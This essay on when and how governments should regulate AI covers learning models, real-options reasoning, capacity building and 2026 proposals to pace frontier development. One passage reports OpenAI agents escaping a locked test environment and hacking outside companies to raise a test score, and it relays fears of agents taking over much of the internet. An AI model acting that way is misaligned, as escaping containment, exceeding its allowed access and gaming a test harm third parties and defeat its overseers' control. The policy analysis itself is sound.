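People may learn some things about AI only by using it. Gans (2024) models this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A single planner decides how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is greater than b, so the planner would never knowingly continue with harmful AI. The planner initially thinks AI is harmful with probability μ.

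The main assumption is about learning. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner discovers this in the first period equals the level of adoption in that period, x. Full adoption always reveals the harm, and zero adoption never does. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the probability to

μ′ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If μ is 40% and x is one half, for example, a period without bad news lowers the probability to 25%.

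Suppose b is 1, d is 3, and second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. At a 40% probability of harm, full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), so a planner who ignored learning would refuse it. But full adoption also reveals the truth. With probability 60%, AI is harmless and the planner goes on to gain 1 in the second period, which adds 0.54 in today's terms. With probability 40%, the planner stops. The total is 0.34, so adoption is worthwhile. With δ for the weight on the second period, full adoption pays whenever

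μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

which is about 49% here, compared with 33% for a planner who learns nothing. (The January 2024 version of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof give a plus.)

This result holds only if the planner can reverse adoption. If society can't abandon AI after adopting it, full adoption at a 40% probability of harm loses 0.38. In that case, learning moves both optimists and mild pessimists towards a partial trial. At a 30% probability of harm, a planner who ignored learning would adopt AI fully, but the best first-period adoption level under the model's payoffs is about 59%. At 35%, the same planner would refuse AI, but the best level is about 46%. Gans contrasts this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assume that knowledge grows over time however little people use the technology, and therefore favour delay.

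The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory testing to work well where a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show whether a model gives dangerous chemical instructions, but it would show much less about what happens to students once they all have a chatbot.

Gans's model is sometimes useful to opponents of regulation, but it covers how fast to adopt AI and includes no rules that the planner could delay. The planner also notices harm and can then end all use of AI, two powers that many governments lack. A government that wanted to follow the model would allow rapid adoption while requiring companies to report harms and giving an agency the power to withdraw products. Damage in the model grows in proportion to use and ends when use ends, so the result does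 not apply to a single accident that does permanent harm. Gans sets aside catastrophic risk from more general AI and the risk that AI concentrates economic and political power.

The same reasoning, applied to rules, supports early trials. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent" learning, which happens whether or not anyone acts, from "dependent" learning, which only the action produces. Drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast is dependent learning. Research on the medicinal uses of wild plants is independent, since biologists can do it without anyone clearing the land. They thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, but noted that where learning is dependent, a small amount of development may provide as much information as a large amount.

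Regulators can learn more about AI technology by waiting than by running a pilot, but a pilot is more informative about how a rule works. Reasoning models weakened the 2023 compute threshold, and the US government would have learned about those models even if it had never adopted a threshold. But it could not have learned by waiting how much a reporting duty costs companies or whether officials can use the reports.

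### Whether waiting keeps the option open

In the worked example, waiting is worth 90.9 because the government is certain to adopt the rule if the risk proves real. But an industry with more money and users next year might block it, and if the chance of adoption falls below 55%, waiting is worth less than the 50 from acting now. Deployment could also make the rule more expensive, since companies would have to change products that people already rely on. The cost would have to rise from 100 to more than 190 to favour acting now on its own, but smaller changes are enough if adoption also becomes less likely. If the cost rises to 140 and the chance of adoption falls to two in three, waiting is worth about 48.

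Neither number is known for AI, but there are reasons to expect movement in this direction, including the entrenchment Collingridge described. Gans adds that market pressure tends to concentrate research on a few designs, so regulators may have no developed alternative to favour by the time a harm appears. He cites nuclear power, where early choices driven by military needs shut out designs that might have been safer, and he recommends public funding for less popular AI designs while they are still behind.

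Dickinson's account of lobbying can support regulating early as well as waiting. If the largest companies can capture an early statute, they can presumably also delay or weaken a later one, when they are richer and better organised. The long procedures that make an old rule hard to revise also slow down a new one. His argument is strongest against detailed early rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and it gives less reason to expect better rules later.

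The theory's origin also complicates the case for waiting. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, building on the land was the irreversible step, and quasi-option value was a reason to delay it. Rinehart treats the rule as the irreversible step and so uses the same theory to argue for delaying regulation. Both steps can be partly irreversible, and the theory favours delaying whichever is harder to undo. Releasing a dangerous model's weights is clearly harder to undo than a rule against the release, but with a paperwork requirement on chatbots, probably neither step is harder to undo. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and still conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is close to existential.

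Some who favour waiting also want one large law immediately. Thierer (2025) urged a House subcommittee to act "promptly" to override state regulation of frontier models. He argued that California and New York were in effect setting rules for the whole country, leaving other states no room to try something lighter. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, likewise prefers a federal baseline to 50 competing regimes. A federal law would address a weakness in the idea of states as separate laboratories, but it is harder to reverse than a state law, and by Rinehart's reasoning Congress should be slow to pass it. Thierer would leave the states free to punish harmful uses under general law, and would give a federal testing centre more authority and money to oversee frontier models. If Congress overrode the states without strengthening that centre, nobody could regulate frontier development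 until Congress acted again.

### How far existing law reaches

Rinehart's main reply to critics is that AI would still be governed during the wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recall powers and many court cases. The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that laws not specific to any technology already address most AI-related harms. It warns that AI-specific rules can ban useful applications while missing harmful ones.

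This argument is largely persuasive for discrimination and consumer fraud. Rinehart points to the Justice Department's case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, both of which applied existing law to algorithms. The Massachusetts attorney general extended consumer protection to AI through an advisory notice, without a new statute. Such cases usually involve an identifiable victim, a company that can pay, and a harm that money can at least partly repair.

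Liability works less well as those features disappear. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion in damage, it can pay for only a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. If a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or no one can trace it to a particular model, there may be no lawsuit. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, observes that enforcement after the event often comes too late to repair the harm, and contrasts it with drug regulation, where the manufacturer has to prove safety before sale. Rinehart accepts that existential risks need separate treatment. He would leave them to the federal government, and he considers detecting them more important than preventing them.

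Relying on general law can also harm companies. Rinehart concedes that the regulator's option to act later leaves them uncertain about future rules. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find mixed evidence that technology regulation itself harms innovation, and more consistent evidence that uncertainty about it does, especially for smaller firms. Pindyck's theory predicts this, because a company that doesn't know which rules are coming has its own reason to postpone investment. The government's flexibility therefore does some harm to the industry that waiting is meant to protect. Courts can create the same uncertainty. Gans cites a 2022 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

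Existing law may also fail to give government the information that makes waiting worthwhile. AI companies treat their data, algorithms and internal decisions as trade secrets, and according to Lawfare, government would see little of them unless agencies had the power to investigate. Some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, have such powers, but others would need new ones. Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention depends on someone having these powers.

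The worked example gives a rough value for those powers. If there is a 20% chance that a year of waiting will show whether the risk is real, and the delay does no harm, waiting is worth 54.5. If a duty to report incidents raises that chance to 60%, waiting is worth 72.7. The reporting duty, which is itself an early AI rule, is therefore worth about 18 to a government that intends to wait. Winter and Bullock favor much more preparation during the wait.

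## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

A government that waits for better information needs people who can interpret it and legal powers to act on it. *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term and use that time to build both, so that they can regulate competently if that becomes necessary. Taxpayers, rather than AI companies, would bear nearly all the cost.

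The argument starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology that powerful would have military uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree. The institutions for this oversight take years to build.

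The fourth assumption makes the matter urgent. A government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within a month could accept the other three and still wait for a danger to appear before acting. The US government can't move that fast because of its budget calendar. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Congress was still working on the budget for the year starting that October, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was moving on to its request for the year after. An official who decided that month that the government's AI testers needed more money would normally have waited more than fifteen months for it before starting to hire.

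Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, and they concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled.

### Why not the market alone, or precaution

Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's distrust of early regulation. They think excessive rules on nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. But nobody thinks private citizens should be allowed to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will eventually regulate it, and an unprepared government might impose harsh rules that hurt the industry without protecting anyone.

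They also reject the strictest precautionary principle, which would prohibit any risky activity until its developer proves it safe, because it does not account for the harm that rules can do. They think their own approach may be compatible with a milder version, endorsed by the EU, that accounts for the downsides of both regulating and not regulating.

They take more seriously the argument that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They accept the logic but doubt that it settles AI policy. Authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped, and advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Because the stakes are enormous on both sides, they fall back on the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society. They admit that this is a rough guide, and it is also a weak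 one for a technology they expect to differ from almost every earlier one.

They also don't trust regulators to forecast a technology and write the right rules in advance. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Watney gives a more recent example in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally favoured including alignment research in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can also teach a model to evade safeguards. A government that had written the old consensus into law would now be enforcing a practice that many experts consider harmful.

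### What each measure buys

Each measure that Winter and Bullock recommend would make some later decision easier. Reporting duties require companies to give an agency information in confidence, which can cover sensitive matters such as security. Transparency duties require companies to publish information, which lets academics and campaigners check their claims. Both duties would give officials practice in handling such information before an emergency.

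The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order, though the government later abandoned it. Winter and Bullock estimated that, in total, the rule would require about five companies to each send an email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but no affected company objected to the basic idea during public comment. OpenAI and Anthropic asked only for changes to the details and for secure handling of their reports. Audits would be the next step, and would cost companies somewhat more but show whether the reports were true.

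Whistleblower protection would give the government information that companies leave out. California law already protects employees who report lawbreaking, but few laws are specific to AI, so an employee could know of a serious danger that breaks no law. The state's SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers only if their job is to manage catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock would extend protection to any employee who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, much as federal law already protects railway workers who report hazards.

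Sharing information helps governments respond faster. If British testers find a dangerous ability in a model, American officials can respond quickly only if a secure channel between them already exists. Companies also need assurance that exchanging safety findings won't break competition law.

Government evaluations show what a model can do, and they train the people who will test the next one. According to NIST (2026), developers often give the US testing centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with the centre allow testing in classified settings. Better security at the companies preserves a developer's option to hold back a model if it discovers a dangerous ability before release. Holding the model back achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights.

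All of these measures depend on expert staff. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than current work requires and to keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call in during an emergency.

### Definitions that can change

A law that applies only to "frontier" models has to define them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold seemed sensible when the legislature passed the bill. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, which could have taken many months. Winter and Bullock would therefore leave the definition to an agency that can update it regularly.

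Earlier versions of the bill had a more flexible definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the dollar figure to assure start-ups that the law would not reach them. That assurance is valuable because uncertainty about regulation seems to harm smaller firms most. A statute could provide some of it by exempting companies below a certain revenue and letting an agency define the covered models.

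A law's choice of what to regulate can cause trouble even when its details are flexible. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator decide much of what counts as "systemic risk", but it permanently attaches the duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. As a result, a company that modifies an existing model often cannot tell whether it has made a new one with its own duties.

### What public capacity costs

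The US testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. CAISSI's teams are small, and its parent body, NIST, requires their members to be US citizens, which rules out many of the field's researchers.

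Two American research groups have estimated what a stronger centre would cost. The Institute for Progress priced the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a larger body, "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities.

| Body or plan | Yearly budget | What the money covers |
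|---|---|---|
| CAISSI in 2026 | $10–11 million | Small teams testing models by voluntary agreement |
| CAISSI, government request for 2027 | $28 million | More testing, including of Chinese models |
| CAISSI, Institute for Progress estimate | At least $84 million | All the AI Action Plan's tasks related to readiness |
| "CAISI+", FAS proposal | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Secure computing and tests for catastrophic risks |
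| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Over 100 technical staff, more than 30 models tested so far |

These sums are small for a national government. The Institute for Progress notes that $84 million would buy one F-35A fighter. But the cost may rise. The British institute has warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It has also warned that the most informative tests may be expensive.

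Winter and Bullock would go much further and commit an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital. In *Import AI 456*, Clark quotes milder wording from the essay, "an extraordinary amount". Winter and Bullock reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history justifies it. On that reasoning, an $84 million centre is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $1.68 billion, a small sum compared with the value of another industrial revolution.

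Almost any measure passes such a test, so passing it doesn't show which one a government should fund first. Governments need to know this because the supply of experts is limited even if the money is not. The same arithmetic could also justify imposing heavy costs on developers. Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion because they think slower innovation would sacrifice benefits as large as the risks. People who want firm limits dispute that claim.

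Hardly anyone publicly opposes the spending. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A House committee has also advanced a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Yet the centre's budget is still about an eighth of the Institute for Progress estimate, a shortfall Watney blames on inertia and low political interest. Winter and Bullock recommend their policies partly because the policies are politically realistic, but wide agreement has so far led to little funding.

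### How capacity differs from many small rules

Building capacity is another way to prepare for several futures. Supporters of a portfolio of rules want a measure suited to each future, while Winter and Bullock want to invest in abilities that would be useful in most of them.

Suppose a government has listed four equally likely dangers, one of which will cause a loss of 100. A rule against any one danger costs 5 and prevents 60 of the loss if that danger occurs. General capacity costs 10 and prevents 30 of the loss whichever danger occurs, because officials notice it sooner and respond better. Adopting all four rules is worth 60 − 20, or 40, while building capacity is worth 30 − 10, or 20. But if there is a 50% chance that the danger is one nobody listed, the rules are worth 0.5 × 60 − 20, or 10, while capacity is still worth 20. With these figures, capacity is the better choice once the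 chance of an unlisted danger exceeds one in three.

Building capacity also depends less on repealing what fails. A government that adopts twenty rules has to identify the ones that fail and repeal them, whereas a testing team can drop a method that doesn't work and try another. This makes capacity attractive to anyone who doubts that governments often repeal rules.

The drawback of building capacity first is that officials learn little about which rules work. After five years of reports and model tests, they might understand AI very well and still not know whether licensing would drive out small firms or whether stricter liability would make developers more careful. They can learn that only from places that have tried such rules. American states could run some of these trials. Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for up to ten years, which the Senate removed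 from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. They would let Congress override state laws only after it had decided what should replace them. In practice, their approach may depend on others trying the rules that they would postpone.

### Whether it suits the industry

AI companies have good reason to support a policy that spends public money and requires little of them. OpenAI has called for a larger role for the US testing centre, some developers have asked for audits, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, agrees with all of the essay's recommendations. Their support is consistent with the claim that the measures are cheap and sensible, but companies would also support measures that delayed stricter rules indefinitely.

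Winter and Bullock do not think companies can govern themselves, because companies put their shareholders first and an industry group cannot force a reckless member to follow its standards. They also argue that people who want stricter rules should support building government capacity in the meantime, since it improves on the present situation and does not stop anyone from campaigning for more. This is convincing as long as the new institutions don't reduce the pressure for stricter laws, which may happen if legislators who have just funded a testing centre feel they have dealt with AI.

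### Whether governments will misuse or neglect it

Giving regulators more power may tempt them to use it too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties, evaluations and better hiring do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, and they point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Clark is less confident about the remaining measures, because a determined government can stretch an authority well beyond what its drafters imagined. In a later article, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule out abuse.

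Recent events at the US centre suggest that neglect and political control are at least as likely. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The centre also stopped publishing its test results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June about reports that the centre had received orders to stop. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, some critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Supervision by elected officials is a poor safeguard if the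 pressure comes from the White House.

Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, worries that new institutions will be destroyed by the next administration. He wants support from both parties, and suggests founding two or three organisations with the same mission but different methods, or building some outside government and bringing them in later. This is a portfolio approach to institutions, since several organisations with separate funders and leaders are less likely to fail together.

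### When to stop preparing and act

Winter and Bullock think governments should regulate once it becomes clear that AI poses an intolerable risk to public safety or national security. They do not specify what evidence would make this clear, and Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when it has become clear. A company can use real-options theory to decide when to build a factory, but only if it can put probabilities on future prices. A government with no agreed probabilities could keep preparing after it should have acted. Winter and Bullock recommend rules with triggers, but choosing a trigger for a specific rule takes some of the foresight that they think governments lack. Choosing a trigger that only forced legislators to vote on whether to act would take less foresight.

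The early measures also involve some guesswork. A reporting duty has to specify which companies must report and on what. If it covers training runs and the danger comes from the way people use a finished model, officials will collect the wrong information and may feel safer than they should. A bad guess does little harm when five companies send a few emails, and an agency with flexible powers can correct it. The potential harm grows as the duties accumulate. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists 23 preparatory measures, one of which would have Congress legislate on risk management, incident reporting, whistleblowers and the published specifications of how models should behave. A programme of that size is already a portfolio of early rules, although most of the rules would require companies to disclose what they do rather than change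 it.

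## The case for firm limits where harm cannot be undone

Disclosure can warn a government about a dangerous AI system, but it does not stop a company from building or releasing one. Supporters of firm limits think some of those steps cannot be reversed, so governments should restrict them before the evidence is complete. They use the same option theory as Rinehart, but they treat the technology rather than the rule as the irreversible step.

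In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2006) turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept the burdens of precaution now to keep the option of preventing that harm later. A companion principle recommends special precautions against the worst case whenever the outcome could be catastrophic.

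### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in what they require. The weak version holds only that a lack of proof does not justify inaction. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this sensible and quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government following the weak version could require safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons before anyone had proved that AI helps to make them, provided the safeguards were cost-effective.

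Winter and Bullock reject the strong version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) describes as "better safe than sorry". The strong version contradicts itself when caution is also dangerous. For example, it forbids releasing a medical AI system that might harm patients, but it also forbids withholding the system, because patients might die without it.

Sunstein's two principles avoid this problem only if "irreversible" has a narrow meaning. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful: the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible in the first sense, because a government can no longer choose to contain the model. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

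Thierer would accept precaution mainly where a harm is highly probable, while Sunstein would sometimes require it where nobody knows the probability. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) adds two reasons to expect too little precaution in practice. People sometimes underestimate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

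### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can also favour restraint. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

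Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but the passage of time provides evidence. Let μ be the probability that one is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, according to

μ(t) / (1 − μ(t)) = [μ(0) / (1 − μ(0))] × e^(−λt)

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. The probability falls to about 13% after ten quiet years and 5% after thirty.

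A planner who wants the greatest total benefit should switch a sector to the new technology once

gain in output this year > μ × λ × η × S

where η is the probability that the sector would be stuck after a disaster and S is the total loss, in today's money, from being stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. With η above zero, the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous wait until a disaster looks very unlikely.

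The illustration assumes that the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Private firms follow the same rule but count only the damage that they bear themselves. The paper gives them the square root of the full damage, so a firm that does damage of 4 counts only 2. These assumptions produce the following approximate dates:

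| Growth of new technology | First sector should switch | Share that should have switched by year 30 | Last sector should switch | Last private firm does switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | 29% | Year 43 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | 14% | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The best adoption path is slow at first and then accelerates. Some of the early delay would make sense even without any danger, because the two technologies start out equally good and there is little to gain from switching. More surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should take longer to spread fully, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay loses only a small part of its benefits, most of which lie far in the future.

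Firms adopt the technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct both mistakes, but the government would need very detailed information to set it. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can correct the order, which a single tax for all sectors cannot do. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under simplifying assumptions, some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation. They call it a "regulatory sandbox", although it involves no supervised testing.

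The dates themselves deserve little weight. The 20% figure is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the paper acknowledges huge uncertainty about all its values. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and it covers how widely society uses a technology, whereas most proposed limits on frontier AI apply to how companies build it.

### Why Gans reached the opposite result

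Gans's planner often adopts AI quickly, because use reveals harm and the planner can then stop. Acemoglu and Lensman change both assumptions. In their model, evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, and some sectors cannot stop. Each combination of assumptions leads to different advice:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence comes with time** | Adopt once the technology is better | Wait, then adopt gradually (Acemoglu and Lensman) |
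| **Evidence comes from use** | Adopt widely and watch for harm (Gans) | Run a limited trial |

Irreversibility justifies restraint, but whether restraint means waiting or running a small trial depends on where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

Evidence about advanced AI may depend on whether capable models exist for researchers to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which are more capable.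 If so, the best time for a limit is after dangerous behaviour appears in the laboratory but before it can do great damage outside, and that period could be short.

### Who wants limits now

MIRI's draft treaty is among the strictest proposals, but many people outside MIRI have asked for something similar. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

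In 2026, the calls also came from inside the industry. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

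The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wanted the ability to impose a limit, so Winter and Bullock could support the statement too.

Amodei went further in September, citing the OpenAI incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) describes the main elements in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks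 whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block releases, internal deployments and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

Amodei also proposed that a company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. This would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on the same day shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new level.

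Amodei only partly agrees with MIRI, since he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His waiting period is strict but fairly easy to reverse. If legislators repealed it, companies could resume their research the same day, and only the lost time would be permanent. A supporter of many reversible measures could therefore include it in a portfolio, although it would have considerable drawbacks.

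### Protections with a threshold

Small measures do not always add up to a strong limit, because some protections achieve little until they cover nearly everyone. As Stanton reports, Amodei warned that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely. A portfolio helps when one success is enough, since ten independent proposals with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. But when every developer must comply, ten developers who each independently have a 90% chance of keeping a safety promise have only a 35% chance of all keeping it.

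The most reckless developer would not apply for an optional licence, so licensing makes it illegal to operate without one. An international limit has the same weakness as an optional licence if companies can move their training to a country that has not joined.

Competition makes partial coverage less stable. Axios describes the developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma in which they might all prefer a slower race, but none can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes to pressure from investors and rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American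 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

During its voluntary delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests that developers can use extra time well, but it cannot show whether a less cautious company would obey a law. A small trial of a limit also does not show how rivals would respond, which is the main thing a government would want to know.

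A limit may also fail because it is too weak. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed wait in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting added about 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. If this ratio keeps falling as waits get longer, a one-year delay would need a wait of more than 170 days.

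Whether 126 days is too little depends on how safety research progresses. If each extra month makes AI somewhat safer, four months are useful, and several modest measures together could add up to a year. But if researchers need a full year to solve a critical problem, a package that provides ten months imposes most of the burden and prevents nothing. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the threshold argument is stronger for coverage than for length.

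### What critics reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and testing, while companies making many small custom models cannot. A $5 million test is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million. Legislators could exempt small companies, but every exemption reduces coverage. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

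The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Testing costs favour large companies, but the waiting period would mainly burden whichever company had the most capable new model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a broader concern about who decides. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself, and he observes that Amodei's company is winning the race. This concern is a reason to keep developers from writing the rules, but it does not weaken the case for having rules.

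*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability would avoid the fixed costs of an approval system, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

Other critics doubt that a slowdown is possible. "Zero chance there will be a slowdown", the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, citing Elon Musk as someone who would never slow down, even leaving China aside. Musk did back the direction of Amodei's September essay, and the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But by early December the United States had passed no new law on the subject. Although Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI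 regulation.

Amodei would respond to Chinese competition by slowing American developers while denying China advanced chips and remote access to data centres, and preventing it from stealing model weights. This could preserve the American lead if the controls slow Chinese developers at least as much as the new rules slow American ones. If they do not, a limit that covers only democracies could give China the lead.

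Delay also causes harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that short delays matter little does not address this harm, because their model adds up economic output over an unlimited future and does not separately count the people who die in the meantime.

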